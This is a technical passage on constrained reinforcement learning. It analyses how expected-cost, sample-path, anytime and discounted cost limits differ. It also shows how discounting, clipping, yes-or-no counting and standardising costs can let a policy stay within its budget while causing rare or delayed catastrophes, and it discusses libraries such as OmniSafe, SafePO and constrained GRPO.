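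Both papers consider only policies that make a fixed choice in each state, and this restriction changes which policy is best here. The yacht adds 10 units of enjoyment for an extra 0.2 of time broke, or 50 per unit. Squandering adds 20 for an extra 0.95, or about 21 per unit. If the agent can choose at random, the best policy for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is to save after a win and buy the yacht after about 64% of losses, for an average enjoyment of 17.75. Losers are then broke about 33% of the time, which is above the limit of 0.3, but winners who save are broke less often and bring the average down to the limit. Squandering would have to be worth more than 77.5 before the best policy used any of the budget on it. A rare branch can therefore have a large allowance that the best policy never uses, because using the budget elsewhere adds more enjoyment.

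### Is the form of the constraint at fault?

Haviv concluded that the form of the constraint is wrong. When a limit on an expected frequency is set at the start, the right action at $y$ depends on what would have happened on other branches.

Chong and colleagues reply that an optimal policy remains optimal if the limit changes with the state. They prove, under the usual conditions on the multiplier, that an optimal policy from $x$ is also optimal from any state $y$ it reaches, provided the problem at $y$ uses the limit left over from the other branches. In Haviv's problem that limit is 0.05, which makes $a$ the right choice at $y$. The multiplier stays the same. They admit that this may not satisfy Haviv, since one can argue that a limit shouldn't depend on the past.

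Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, turn the changing limit into a general method by treating the budget as part of the state. At each random event, the budget may rise on some branches and fall on others, as long as the average change is zero. The final cost must then stay within the final budget with probability one. They prove that these conditions are equivalent to the original limit on expected cost, and that a policy based on both the state and the current budget is time consistent.

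In the example where 99% of episodes take the common branch, the budget starts at 25. It falls by 5 to 20 on the common branch and rises by 495 to 520 on the rare one, so the expected change is 0.99 × (−5) + 0.01 × 495 = 0. In Haviv's problem, the limit rises from 0.125 to 0.2 in chain 1 and falls to 0.05 at $y$. Every episode stays within its budget only because the budget changes with the branch the episode takes. A time-consistent policy can still cause a cost of 520 on the rare branch.

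Whether the moving limit is reasonable depends on what the designer wants to limit. If a company must keep the total number of accidents across its fleet below some figure, accidents in chain 1 use up part of the allowance, and vehicles at $y$ should drive more carefully to compensate. If the limit is there to protect the people in each vehicle, what happens to other vehicles is irrelevant, because safety in one vehicle does not protect the people in another.

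Chong and colleagues suggest that constraints should apply only to the consequences of decisions. The agent has no influence over chain 1, so the designer should set no limit there and apply a limit of 0.125 separately to chains 2 and 3. The agent at $y$ can then choose $b$, as Haviv's intuition requires. This works well when the designer can list the chains and knows which ones the agent can avoid. In a larger problem, separating avoidable harm from bad luck may take most of the designer's effort.

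### Limits on every episode

Haviv's own remedy was to apply the limit to every run, as a sample-path constraint. Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, had studied such constraints for long-run average costs. In some classes of problem they are equivalent to a limit on the expected average, but in many others the two permit different policies and have different optimal ones. The sample-path version also has a practical advantage. If every state can be reached from every other and some policy satisfies the constraint, there is a nearly optimal policy that applies one fixed rule based on the current state. Such a policy may not exist under a limit on the expected average. *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991) extends the existence result to problems with several chains.

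In the lottery example, a sample-path limit of 0.3 rules out both squandering, which has a cost of 1, and buying the yacht after a loss, which has a cost of 0.4. It still lets winners and losers behave differently. Chong and colleagues note that in a variant where winners also have the option of buying a yacht, they can do so and stay within the limit.

Haviv's problem, however, has no solution under a sample-path limit. Half of all runs end in chain 1, where the frequency is 0.2 whatever the agent does, so no policy keeps every run below 0.125. Similarly, if a rare branch costs at least 30 however the agent acts, no policy can keep the cost of every episode within a limit of 25. An expected-cost budget has the advantage that a policy can still meet it when some high-cost outcomes are unavoidable.

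A limit on a long-run average also does nothing about a single catastrophe, even if it holds with probability one. A cost of 10,000 spread over an endless run averages zero. To rule it out, the designer has to limit the running total. The anytime constraint of McMahan and Zhu does this:

$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t \le B \ \text{ for every step } k\Big) = 1 .$$

When costs are never negative, the running total never falls, so requiring it to stay within $B$ at every step is the same as requiring every episode's total to stay within $B$. When some costs are negative, as with refuelling, the requirement at every step is stricter, because a car that runs out of fuel before the next station cannot reach it to refuel.

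### The budget as part of the state

To keep the total cost of every episode within a limit, an agent must track its cost so far. Suppose the limit is 25 and the first step costs 0 or 25 with equal probability. In the second step, the agent can either earn a reward of 100 at a cost of 25 or do nothing. An agent that ignores its past costs must always do nothing, because acting after a first step that cost 25 would bring the total to 50. An agent that tracks them can act whenever the first step cost 0, and earns 50 on average. The reward could be arbitrarily large, so the loss from ignoring past costs has no upper limit. McMahan and Zhu prove that this can happen with a single state, two actions and two steps.

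Their solution adds the accumulated cost to the state and removes every action that has any chance of taking the total above the budget. This leaves a problem without constraints, which standard methods can solve. The best policy no longer needs to randomise, because if a randomised policy never exceeds the budget, neither does any action it might select, so the agent can take the best of those actions each time.

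Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, had already converted an almost-sure limit on a discounted loss into a standard problem. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, brought the idea to neural-network training. Their method changes the environment and leaves the learning algorithm alone. Without discounting, it works like this:

1. At the start of the episode, set the remaining budget $z$ to $d$ and show it to the agent as part of the state.
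2. After each step, subtract that step's cost from $z$.
3. While $z$ is at least zero, give the agent its normal reward. Once $z$ is negative, replace the reward at every step with a penalty of size $n$.

If $n$ were infinite, any policy with a finite expected penalty would stay within the budget with probability one. Training needs a finite $n$, and Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values converge to those of the infinite case as $n$ grows. The budget is the starting value of $z$, so an agent trained on a range of budgets can also work with whichever one the designer sets later. In tests on simulated robots, very large penalties made training less stable.

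For any finite $n$, though, the agent again maximises an average. In the two-route problem, it would still take the risky route on every trip if the total penalty for a breach were worth less than 400 units of reward. The penalty also does not depend on the size of the breach. Once $z$ is negative, it stays negative, and the agent receives the same penalty at each remaining step whatever it does. An agent that has overspent by 1 therefore has no reason to avoid a further cost of 10,000.

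Showing the agent its running cost does not by itself limit the cost of every episode. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, also track cumulative violation in the state, but they use a penalty that rises at a bounded rate and let later savings offset earlier violations. They aim to learn quickly under a limit on average cost. With high probability, both the total violation and the reward lost during learning grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps.

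### What the stricter limits cost

An agent under an anytime constraint usually gets less reward because it can't offset high costs in one episode with low costs in another. It also has to avoid any action with even a tiny chance of exceeding the budget. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that this can be too restrictive for some applications. For example, a car that has to rule out every conceivable collision may be unable to drive at all.

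Finding the best policy also becomes much harder. McMahan and Zhu prove that the problem is NP-complete even with one state, two actions and fixed whole-number costs and rewards. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. At each step the agent either leaves an item or takes it, gaining its value as reward and incurring its weight as cost.

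Under an expected-cost budget, the same puzzle is easy because the agent can take an item with probability one half, which adds half its weight to the average. The agent sorts the items by value per unit of weight and takes them in that order until the next one would exceed the budget. It then takes that item with the probability that uses up the remaining budget. Limiting only the average weight makes the problem tractable, but it also allows individual episodes to go over the limit.

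Finding even one policy that satisfies two or more anytime constraints is NP-hard. For chance constraints, *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that nobody had found an efficient algorithm, even an approximate one, more than a decade after they were introduced.

These are worst-case results, and many practical problems are far easier. The difficulty depends on how many different running totals of cost the agent may have to remember. The speeding robots incur only whole-number costs, so a budget of 25 allows 26 possible totals, and the number of states grows at most 26-fold. Costs with many decimal places make the problem harder, because almost every sequence of actions can produce a different total. On random knapsack-style problems of this kind, McMahan and Zhu's exact method took about a minute for 15 steps.

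Rounding the costs down to a coarser scale keeps the number of totals manageable. With one constraint and a permitted overrun of 10%, their approximate method solved problems of 100 steps in about two seconds. The method guarantees at least the best return available under the original budget, but an episode may cost up to 27.5 when the budget is 25. Running it with a budget of about 22.7 keeps every episode within 25, but lowers the guaranteed return to the best available at 22.7, which can be much lower.

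## A catastrophe that arrives late under discounting

In the examples so far, the catastrophe was rare because the agent seldom took the risk or seldom reached the branch where the harm occurred. If the budget applies to discounted cost, a policy can cause a catastrophe in every episode and still stay within budget, as long as the catastrophe comes late enough.

Suppose an episode costs nothing until step 1,000, when a catastrophe with a cost of 100,000 is certain. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its discounted cost is

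$$0.99^{1000} \times 100{,}000 \approx 4.3,$$

which is less than a fifth of the budget of 25. With $\gamma = 0.999$, it is about 36,800, nearly 1,500 times the budget. The two discount factors look almost the same, and over a few steps they are, but the difference compounds:

| Step of the catastrophe | Discounted cost, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Discounted cost, $\gamma = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36,600 | 90,500 |
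| 500 | 657 | 60,600 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 36,800 |

A certain catastrophe of cost $M$ fits within the budget at step $t$ if $\gamma^t M \le d$, or

$$t \ge \frac{\ln(M/d)}{\ln(1/\gamma)} .$$

For $M = 100{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the earliest permitted step for the catastrophe is 826. Multiplying the catastrophe's cost by ten only moves that step to 1,055, whereas in the two-route problem the same change made the catastrophe ten times as rare.

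### Postponing a failure instead of preventing it

Under discounting, an agent can reduce the discounted cost of any harm by delaying it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a delay of 69 steps halves that cost.

Suppose a machine has a worn part that will fail at step 500, at a cost of 100,000. At the start of the episode, the agent can replace the part, which prevents the failure but loses 20 units of reward. It can also patch the part, which loses only 1 unit and delays the failure to step 1,000. If it does nothing, the discounted cost is 657, far above the budget. Patching reduces this to 4.3. The best policy under the discounted budget patches the part in about 97% of episodes and does nothing in the other 3%, which uses up the rest of the budget. It never replaces the part, so the machine fails in every episode. With $\gamma = 1$, patching would have no effect on the cost, and the best policy would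 replace the part in all but one episode in 4,000.

An agent may even put off a cost forever. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six positions in a row, numbered 0 to 5. The agent starts at 0 and should reach the goal at 5. Each step takes it one position left or right, and a step from position $x$ has a cost of $x+1$. If the agent tries to go left from 0, it stays there at a cost of 1. The direct route to the goal has a total cost of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, after which the agent stops and incurs no further cost. Staying at 0 forever has a cost of 1 per step, so its total undiscounted cost is infinite.

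With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at 0 has a discounted cost of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, and the route to the goal has a discounted cost of about 11.4. An agent that minimises discounted cost therefore stays at 0, as it does for any discount factor below about 0.916. At 0.99 the agent goes to the goal, but it stays at 0 if the row is lengthened to put the goal 15 steps away.

This example has no budget, and the agent avoids a cost it should accept. But the cause is the same as with the machine, because discounting makes a large cost now outweigh an endless series of later ones. Georgiev and colleagues prove that whenever an agent can reach the goal but can also go round in a loop, some choice of costs and discount factor makes the loop optimal.

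They are sceptical of simply moving the discount factor closer to 1 and prefer to let the agent stop at the goal, which keeps the total cost finite without discounting. They also consider minimising the average cost per step, with the agent returning to the start each time it reaches the goal. This avoids discounting but can still favour a low-cost loop that never reaches the goal, unless the designer adds a bonus for arriving. A badly chosen bonus can make a shorter but higher-cost route optimal.

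A limit that must hold in every episode does not remove the incentive to delay if it applies to discounted cost. Piunovskiy tracks the remaining budget $\hat d_t$ under such a limit with the rule

$$\hat d_{t+1} = \frac{\hat d_t - c_t}{\gamma} .$$

Dividing the remaining budget by $\gamma$ expresses it in next-step costs, which count for less. An unused budget therefore grows by about 1% per step at $\gamma = 0.99$. If the agent has used none of a budget of 25 by step 1,000, it can incur a cost of about 579,000 at that step. Every episode could then contain five catastrophes of 100,000 each, and the constraint would still hold with probability one.

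### Converting a limit on unsafe steps

Designers usually think of limits in undiscounted terms, such as the number of unsafe steps allowed in an episode. An algorithm that uses discounted costs needs a discounted budget, so someone has to convert the limit.

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, do this for simulated robots that collect bonuses while avoiding obstacles. An unsafe step costs 1 and a safe one costs 0, and at most 10% of steps may be unsafe. With episodes of 1,000 steps, this is a limit of 100 unsafe steps. The conversion assumes that unsafe steps are spread evenly over the episode. If each of $N$ steps has an expected cost of $d_{\text{rate}}$, the expected discounted cost is

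$$d = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t d_{\text{rate}} = \frac{d_{\text{rate}}\,(1-\gamma^N)}{1-\gamma} .$$

For a long episode, $\gamma^N$ is close to zero, so they simplify this to $d_{\text{rate}}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted budget is 0.1/0.01 = 10. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the simplification would be much too high, giving 100 instead of 63.

The conversion is correct for evenly spread violations, but the agent chooses when to violate. Consider a policy that is safe up to step 229 and unsafe at every step from 230 to the end of the episode at step 999. Its discounted cost is

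$$\sum_{t=230}^{999} 0.99^t = \frac{0.99^{230} - 0.99^{1000}}{0.01} \approx 9.9 .$$

This is within the budget of 10, but the policy has 770 unsafe steps, nearly eight times the original limit. The conversion also fails in the other direction. A policy that is unsafe for the first 11 steps and safe for the remaining 989 has a discounted cost of about 10.5, which exceeds the budget.

The next table shows how many unsafe steps the converted budget permits if they all come at the start of the episode or all at the end.

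| Intended limit per 1,000 steps | $\gamma$ | Discounted budget | Permitted if all come first | Permitted if all come last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.99 | 2.5 | 2 | 633 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 10 | 10 | 770 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 63 | 65 | 158 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If the running budget of 25 is meant to limit undiscounted cost, it converts to a discounted budget of 2.5. The catastrophe of 100,000 at step 1,000 would exceed that budget, but one of 50,000 would not. A designer who skips the conversion and applies 25 directly to discounted cost allows 250 evenly spread unsafe steps, or 862 if they all come at the end.

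The training method in *Feasible Actor-Critic* offers some protection against this. It is designed mainly to make the limit hold from each starting state where possible, not just on average. The formal constraint covers only starting states, but in training the algorithm samples states from throughout past episodes and compares the expected discounted cost from each with the limit. For the policy that turns unsafe at step 230, the expected discounted cost from that step onwards is almost 100, ten times the limit, so training would penalise the policy.

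Restarting the discounting at every step would in fact nearly restore the original limit. Let $V_t$ be the expected discounted cost from step $t$ to the end of the episode, discounted back to step $t$. The expected cost of step $t$ itself is then $V_t - \gamma V_{t+1}$, and adding these up gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\mathbb{E}[c_t] = V_0 + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{N-1}V_t .$$

If every $V_t$ is at most 10, the right-hand side is at most 10 + 0.01 × 999 × 10, or about 110 unsafe steps. The agent can no longer gain by delaying a violation, because the violation counts in full once its step arrives. The bound applies to a policy that meets the limit at every step. Training does not guarantee such a policy, and some states may be so dangerous that no policy can meet the limit from them.

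### Training on discounted costs, testing on totals

In many experiments, the discounted budget is only part of the training procedure. For example, the implementations that Tetteh and Fleming study train their value functions on discounted costs, although the budget applies to undiscounted totals. The multiplier $\lambda$ may follow the actual costs of recent episodes, in which case the algorithm uses those costs to set the penalty but discounted costs to estimate which actions were responsible.

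*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that drives to a goal among eight cylindrical obstacles in episodes of up to 300 steps. Each step spent too close to an obstacle incurs a cost of 1. The multiplier update uses undiscounted episode costs, but the cost critic, the network that estimates the future cost of an action, uses $\gamma = 0.99$ because discounting makes its training more stable. He, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that discounting "mildly downweights later violations".

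How mild the effect is depends on how long after an action its consequences occur. The critic weights a violation 10 steps after the action at 90% of its size, which is probably good enough for steering around an obstacle, but it weights one 200 steps after the action at only 13%. An early choice between two corridors could have consequences that late. Their algorithm also gives the agent a remaining cost allowance that follows the same rule as Piunovskiy's, so an unused allowance grows about twentyfold over 300 steps.

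Updating the multiplier $\lambda$ with undiscounted costs partly compensates for a critic that discounts them. If the agent patches the machine in every episode, each batch has an average cost of 100,000, so $\lambda$ keeps rising. The critic's discounted estimate of the late failure's cost is only 4.3, but once $4.3\lambda$ exceeds the 19 extra units of reward from patching the part instead of replacing it, the agent replaces it.

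However, a higher multiplier raises the penalty on all costs in the same proportion, so it can't correct their relative weights. Suppose replacing the part is itself slightly hazardous and has an immediate cost of 5. The penalty for a replacement is now $5\lambda$, and the penalty for a patch is still $4.3\lambda$. The agent prefers the patch at every value of $\lambda$ because it has the higher reward and the lower penalty. The true episode cost is 5 with a replacement, well within the budget of 25, but 100,000 with a patch. The multiplier would rise after every batch, but the agent would still choose the patch.

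This happens only if the agent cannot correct the decision later. If it could still replace the part at step 990, the critic would value the failure ten steps ahead at about 90,000, and the agent would replace the part. Discounted critics are therefore least reliable for early decisions that have irreversible effects much later. Testing on undiscounted totals at least reveals the failure if the test episodes run long enough to include it.

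### When discounting is harmless

Over a short enough horizon, discounting changes little. If the discounted budget is $d$ and costs are never negative, every cost up to step $H$ has a weight of at least $\gamma^H$, so

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H}\mathbb{E}[c_t] \le \frac{d}{\gamma^H} .$$

With $d = 25$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 27.6 for $H = 10$ and 68 for $H = 100$. At $H = 1{,}000$ it is 579,000, the same as with the untouched budget. A discount factor of 0.9999 would lower it to 27.6. The designer could instead keep $\gamma = 0.99$ and shrink the discounted budget to $25 \times 0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.001. But then the policy could take an unsafe first step in only about one episode in 900.

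In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) use a discounted limit as a conservative substitute for a chance constraint. They train a policy for treating sepsis only on hospital records. A step costs 1 if the patient's condition and the chosen treatment fall outside the range that the records cover, and 0 otherwise. They want the probability of any such step up to step $H$ to stay below $\beta$. Their lemma states that, for any $\beta$, an expected discounted cost of at most $\beta$ guarantees this if the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the horizon is short enough.

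Since the expected number of unsafe steps up to $H$ is an upper bound on this probability, the proof only has to show that the discounted cost is at least as large as that number. The discounted cost gives less than full weight to unsafe steps up to $H$, but it also includes those after $H$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the shortfall from discounting the earlier steps shrinks and the later steps count for more, so the discounted cost is larger once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1.

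This argument works only if the policy has some expected unsafe steps after $H$. If a policy's only unsafe step comes at $H$, the discounted cost is too low for every $\gamma$ below 1 because nothing offsets the undercount. The guarantee then weakens to a probability of at most $\beta/\gamma^H$. The lemma also assumes that the set of possible policies is compact (roughly, closed and bounded), so that one discount factor can work for all of them. It applies to a model learned from the records, and Yan and colleagues describe their extension of the argument to real patients as heuristic.

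The weaker guarantee may be enough in their application, where the records cover up to 72 hours in four-hour intervals, or about 18 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\beta = 1\%$, the probability of leaving the supported range would be at most 1.2%. For a robot with episodes of 1,000 steps, the same calculation gives an upper bound far above 1, which doesn't limit the probability.

Discounting is also exact when it represents a real chance that the process will end, an interpretation Piunovskiy uses in a proof. Suppose that after each step the process continues with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise stops for good. It then reaches step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$, so its expected undiscounted cost equals the expected discounted cost of the same process if it never stopped.

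With $\gamma = 0.99$, the process lasts 100 steps on average, and only about 43 in a million runs reach step 1,000. A catastrophe at that step really would have an expected cost of 4.3. It would be certain only for the few runs that got that far, like a catastrophe on a rarely reached branch. Under this interpretation, the agent is also right to postpone harm, because the process may end before the harm occurs.

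This justifies the discount factor only if the chance of ending at each step matches it. If the machine has a 0.1% chance of retirement at each step, the correct factor is 0.999 and the expected cost is 36,800. Ending the process must also prevent the harm. Switching off a robot prevents its future collisions, but shutting a chemical plant does not stop a corroded tank from leaking. Few designers choose 0.99 because they have measured a 1% chance of ending, and a simulated episode that always runs for 1,000 steps has no chance of ending early.

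### A separate discount factor for cost

Reward and cost can have different discount factors. Piunovskiy's model allows this, as does the constrained problem in Ma and colleagues' *Feasible Actor-Critic*, although their experiments set both factors to 0.99. A designer could discount reward to make learning easier and leave cost undiscounted, as Chow and colleagues did for one of their safety constraints.

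This makes the best policy more complicated. With discount factors $\gamma_r$ for reward and $\gamma_c$ for cost, the multiplier method maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma_r^t\Big(r_t - \lambda\Big(\frac{\gamma_c}{\gamma_r}\Big)^t c_t\Big)\Big] .$$

If the discount factors for reward and cost are equal, the penalty on a unit of cost relative to reward is always $\lambda$. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$ and $\gamma_c = 1$, this penalty grows by about 1% per step and is roughly 23,000 times as large at step 1,000 as at the start. The best action in a given state can therefore depend on the time step, so a policy that depends only on the state may not be optimal.

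One of Piunovskiy's examples combines a discounted objective with an undiscounted limit. A server handles one customer at a time and turns away anyone who arrives while it is busy, at a discounted penalty. It can work faster for an undiscounted charge per step, and the total of these charges must stay within a fixed limit in every run. The best policy uses the faster service whenever there is a customer and enough of the budget left. Since the unspent budget no longer grows, saving it for later brings no advantage.

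## Costs that are clipped, standardised or counted as yes or no

Discounting shrinks a cost according to when it occurs. Training software and benchmarks also change costs according to their size, usually for good practical reasons. These changes can bring a policy within the budget without making it safer.

Suppose a policy runs for 1,000 episodes. In 999 of them it commits ten minor violations that cost 1 each, so the episode cost is 10. In the remaining episode, a single step causes a catastrophe with a cost of 100,000. The mean is

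$$\frac{999 \times 10 + 100{,}000}{1{,}000} = 109.99,$$

more than four times the budget of 25. The table shows the same episodes after three common transformations. Clipping replaces every episode cost above a cap, here 100, with the cap itself. Counting gives each unsafe step a cost of 1, however bad the step was. Standardising subtracts the mean from each episode cost and divides the result by the standard deviation.

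| | Ordinary episode | Catastrophe | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cost | 10 | 100,000 | 109.99 |
| Clipped at 100 | 10 | 100 | 10.09 |
| Unsafe steps counted | 10 | 1 | 9.99 |
| Standardised | −0.03 | 31.6 | 0 |

The policy meets the budget if its costs are clipped or counted as yes or no. Standardised costs average zero over any set of episodes, so the policy would meet a budget of 25 even if every episode were a catastrophe.

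### What a clipped or counted cost permits

With raw costs and a budget of 25, Markov's bound limits episodes that cost 100,000 to 250 per million. Capping the cost at 100 raises the limit to 25/100, or 250,000 per million, however bad the catastrophe is. If ordinary episodes still cost 10, one episode in six could be a catastrophe within the budget. The cap would have to be above 15,010 for the table's 1,000 catastrophes per million episodes to exceed the budget.

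Counting costs as yes or no is even more permissive here. A policy that caused the catastrophe in every episode would have a mean cost of 1 and would look ten times as safe as a policy with only minor violations.

Yes-or-no step costs are common in the field's benchmarks. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) describes Safety Gym as the first standard set of environments for safe reinforcement learning and Safety-Gymnasium as its extension. Tetteh and Fleming explain that the cost of a step in Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks is the sum of several yes-or-no violation signals. The speeding tasks have only one such signal, so a robot slightly above the speed threshold incurs the same cost as one at three times the threshold. The total cost of a 1,000-step episode therefore cannot exceed 1,000, so these tasks cannot test how an algorithm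 handles a rare cost of 100,000.

A limit such as "at most 25 unsafe steps" works well if all the violations it counts are about equally bad. If it counts both scratches and catastrophes, the catastrophes again need a separate, much smaller budget.

Eckel and colleagues object that a limit on total cost treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones. They compare two paths with similar total costs near a forbidden zone. One path has eight unsafe steps in a row, and the other never has more than three. They propose a measure that takes the longest run of unsafe steps in each episode, divides it by the episode's length, keeps the highest value in each batch and averages over batches. This measures how long a violation lasts but not how bad it is. The catastrophe in the table lasts one step, so its episode would score lower than an ordinary episode of the same length if the ordinary episode's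 ten minor violations came in a row.

Another option is to constrain the measured quantity itself. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, develop constraints on a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. They apply the measure to individual steps, and it accepts any bounded quantity, so a designer could limit a robot's measured speed instead of the number of steps above a threshold. For a cost $c_t$, the CVaR version replaces the step's cost with

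$$\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\max(c_t - \nu,\, 0),$$

where training also has to find the level $\nu$. Costs below $\nu$ all count the same, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ any excess above $\nu$ counts ten times over. Clipping does the reverse, since it keeps the differences among small costs and removes those among large ones.

Suppose the speed limit is 3 metres per second, and a robot travels at 2 for 990 steps and exceeds the limit for the other ten. The count of unsafe steps is 10 whether it travels at 3.1 or at 20 during those steps. Its mean speed is below 3 either way, because the slow steps offset the fast ones. But the average speed over the fastest 10% of steps is 2.11 in the first case and 3.8 in the second, so a limit of 3 on this average would rule out only the second. (These figures ignore discounting.) This average pools steps from all episodes, so limiting it does not directly control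 the worst 10% of episodes.

### Why the size of an outlier cancels

The catastrophe's standardised score of 31.6 depends only on the number of episodes. Let $N-1$ episodes cost $a$ and one cost $a + \Delta$, with $\Delta > 0$. The mean is $a + \Delta/N$, so the outlier lies $\Delta(N-1)/N$ above it and each other episode lies $\Delta/N$ below it. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

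$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{\Delta^2(N-1)^2}{N^2} + (N-1)\frac{\Delta^2}{N^2}\right] = \frac{\Delta^2(N-1)}{N^2}.$$

Dividing the outlier's distance by $\sigma$ gives

$$\frac{\Delta(N-1)/N}{\Delta\sqrt{N-1}/N} = \sqrt{N-1}.$$

This score is 31.6 for $N = 1{,}000$ and 2.6 for $N = 8$. Since $\Delta$ cancels, an episode that cost 11 among 999 that cost 10 would also score 31.6. Some software divides by $N-1$ instead of $N$ to compute the variance, which lowers the score for $N = 8$ to 2.5, but $\Delta$ still cancels.

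No standardised score in a set of $N$ values can exceed $\sqrt{N-1}$. The scores add up to zero, and their squares add up to $N$. If one score is $z$, the others add up to $-z$, so their squares add up to at least $z^2/(N-1)$. Then $z^2 + z^2/(N-1) \le N$, which simplifies to $z^2 \le N-1$. In a group of eight, therefore, no catastrophe can score more than about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean.

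### The budget check and the policy update

The multiplier update compares costs with the budget, so rescaling those costs changes which policies the constraint permits. Rescaling only the costs used in the policy update leaves the constraint unchanged but can change what the agent learns.

OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, can standardise the cost of each step with a running mean and standard deviation, using a normaliser with a clipping limit of 5. The policy and the cost critic then train on the standardised costs, but the library adds up the original costs for each episode and uses the average of these totals to update the multiplier. The function that sets up the environment turns cost normalisation on by default, but each algorithm's configuration overrides this. *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide for the related library SafePO, lists cost normalisation among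 the settings that affect performance. The guide's example code normalises only the agent's observations, sets the cost limit to 25 and updates the multiplier from total episode costs.

If the budget check uses raw costs, $\lambda$ rises when the mean is 109.99, but that helps only if the policy update ranks the alternatives correctly. Suppose the agent could follow a careful policy that costs 12 in every episode, well within the budget, but earns slightly less reward. If the policy update clips episode costs at 100, the reckless policy appears to cost 10.09 and the careful one 12. The reckless policy also earns more, so no value of $\lambda$ makes the agent switch, as with the discounted critic that underestimated the cost of a late breakdown.

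Standardising costs within small groups has a similar effect. Suppose each group has four careful episodes and four reckless ones, and each reckless episode has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. In 99.6% of groups there is no catastrophe and the careful episodes cost more, so they score +1 on cost and the reckless ones score −1. In the other 0.4%, the catastrophic episode scores 2.6 and the other seven about −0.38, so the four reckless episodes average 0.38. Over many groups, the reckless episodes average about −0.99. A higher $\lambda$ therefore pushes the agent towards recklessness, even though the true mean cost of a reckless episode is nine times that of a careful one.

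The division by the standard deviation causes this, because subtracting the mean alone keeps the size of the catastrophe. Without the division, the reckless episodes would average about 49 above the group mean and the careful ones 49 below it, and a higher $\lambda$ would favour the careful policy. OmniSafe's policy update uses advantages, which estimate how much better or worse an action turned out than the agent expected. The code divides only the reward advantages by their standard deviation and just subtracts the mean from the cost advantages, although a comment in the code describes the same standardisation for both. AReaL's *PPO, GRPO, and Related Algorithms*, a guide to software for training language models, also gives a configuration that subtracts a group mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

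The multiplier update can also hide how large a violation is. SafePO updates $\lambda$ with Adam, an optimiser that divides each change by a running measure of the size of recent changes. With SafePO's example settings, the first update raises $\lambda$ from 0.001 to about 0.036 whether the average episode cost was 50 or 100,000. Whether the average cost is over budget still determines if $\lambda$ rises or falls, but a much larger violation doesn't make it rise much faster.

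### Standardised costs in group-relative training

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method for training language models, normally uses small groups of runs. It runs the current policy several times and scores each run by its return, standardised within the group. It doesn't use a learned estimate of future reward, as *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) explains.

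*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds cost limits to group relative policy optimization. Each cost is 1 if an episode violates a constraint and 0 if it does not, and the budget is the permitted violation rate. The multipliers respond to the raw violation rate, but the policy update uses standardised costs.

Standardising yes-or-no costs loses no information about severity, because they never contained any, but it does change how much each violation counts. If $k$ of $N$ episodes violate the constraint, each violation has a standardised cost of $\sqrt{(N-k)/k}$. In a group of eight episodes, a single violation scores 2.6, while four violations score 1 each. Each violation therefore has more influence when violations are rare, which is arguably what a designer wants.

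Girgis and colleagues are mainly concerned with the order of the calculation. One way is to subtract the weighted costs from the reward and then standardise the result. The other is to standardise the reward and each cost separately and then combine them using the multipliers. With the first method, the effective weight on cost $k$ becomes

$$\tilde\lambda_k = \lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_{C_k}}{\sigma_S},$$

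where $\sigma_{C_k}$ is the standard deviation of that cost within the group and $\sigma_S$ is that of the combined score. Suppose all eight episodes earn the same reward and one violates the only constraint. Then $\sigma_S = \lambda_k\sigma_{C_k}$, so the effective weight is 1 for any positive $\lambda_k$. The violating episode scores −2.6 whether the multiplier is 0.9 or 0.001, and the multiplier no longer controls the penalty.

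They tested both orders on a 10 × 10 grid where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low, with a 1% limit on the rate of each violation. When the method combined reward and costs before standardising them, both violation rates soon fell close to zero and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. When it standardised them separately first, the rates rose towards the limit, as they should if using the budget earns more reward. The rescaling error in the first case made the agent too cautious, so such errors do not always make a policy more dangerous.

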